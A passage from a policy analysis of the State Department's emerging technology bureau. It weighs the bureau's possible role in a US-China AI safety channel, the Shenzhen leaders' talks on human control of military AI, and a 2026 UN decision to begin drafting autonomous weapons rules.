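Sending such a message would involve several agencies. The company would have to tell the government what had happened, and technical experts at CISA or the Commerce Department would have to confirm it. Someone would then need the authority to tell a rival power about an embarrassing failure without waiting days for approval. ET could help prepare by negotiating what counts as an incident and what each message should contain.

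The bureau might not operate the US-China AI safety channel. The State Department's National and Nuclear Risk Reduction Center exchanges urgent messages with other governments, and the 2025 reorganization moved it to the intelligence bureau, INR. The Pentagon could also claim a role, because the agreement to set up the channel committed the two countries to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

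The May 2024 meeting in Geneva between American and Chinese officials on AI risks is a precedent for who might attend the dialogue. A White House official and the acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology led the American side. The envoy's work has since moved to CDP, so CDP could claim the State Department's seat. ET could also claim it, based on DiNanno's instructions on AI threats. Vu, who speaks Mandarin and recently ran the embassy in Beijing, would be a natural choice.

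It is not established who represented the United States in the dialogue. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026) noted that no written statement released after the talks contained this promise. The leaders' meeting may have replaced the November round, or officials may have met separately.

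Only the President and the Treasury Secretary spoke publicly for the American side. No role for ET is documented. This cannot count in the bureau's favor, but it should not count against it either, because presidents often announce summit agreements themselves and the officials who prepare them rarely appear.

### The UN decision on autonomous weapons

On 21 November 2026, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to begin writing international rules for autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person approving each strike. They had been discussing the subject for 13 years. Experts now have two years to draft a text, according to *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, 2026). The governments left open whether the text will be legally binding.

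The United States got part of what it wanted. It had proposed a five-year process toward a nonbinding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules. The conference chose a much shorter timetable but did not commit anyone to a treaty. Such talks normally proceed by consensus, so the United States must at least have decided not to block the result.

The preference for a nonbinding agreement fits DiNanno's insistence on verifiable arms control, because inspectors would find the software in a drone as hard to check as the software in a nuclear command system. But it fits less well with Bessent's account of the talks in Shenzhen. If the United States and China have really agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions, American negotiators could offer that principle in Geneva as a starting point for the text.

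ET may not handle autonomous weapons, since officials left them out when they described the bureau in March 2026. The arms control and nonproliferation bureau would be another obvious choice to lead, and the department's lawyers and the Pentagon would need to take part in either case. It is not established who was in the American delegation in November, and no role for ET is documented, so the decision does not show whether the bureau has influence.
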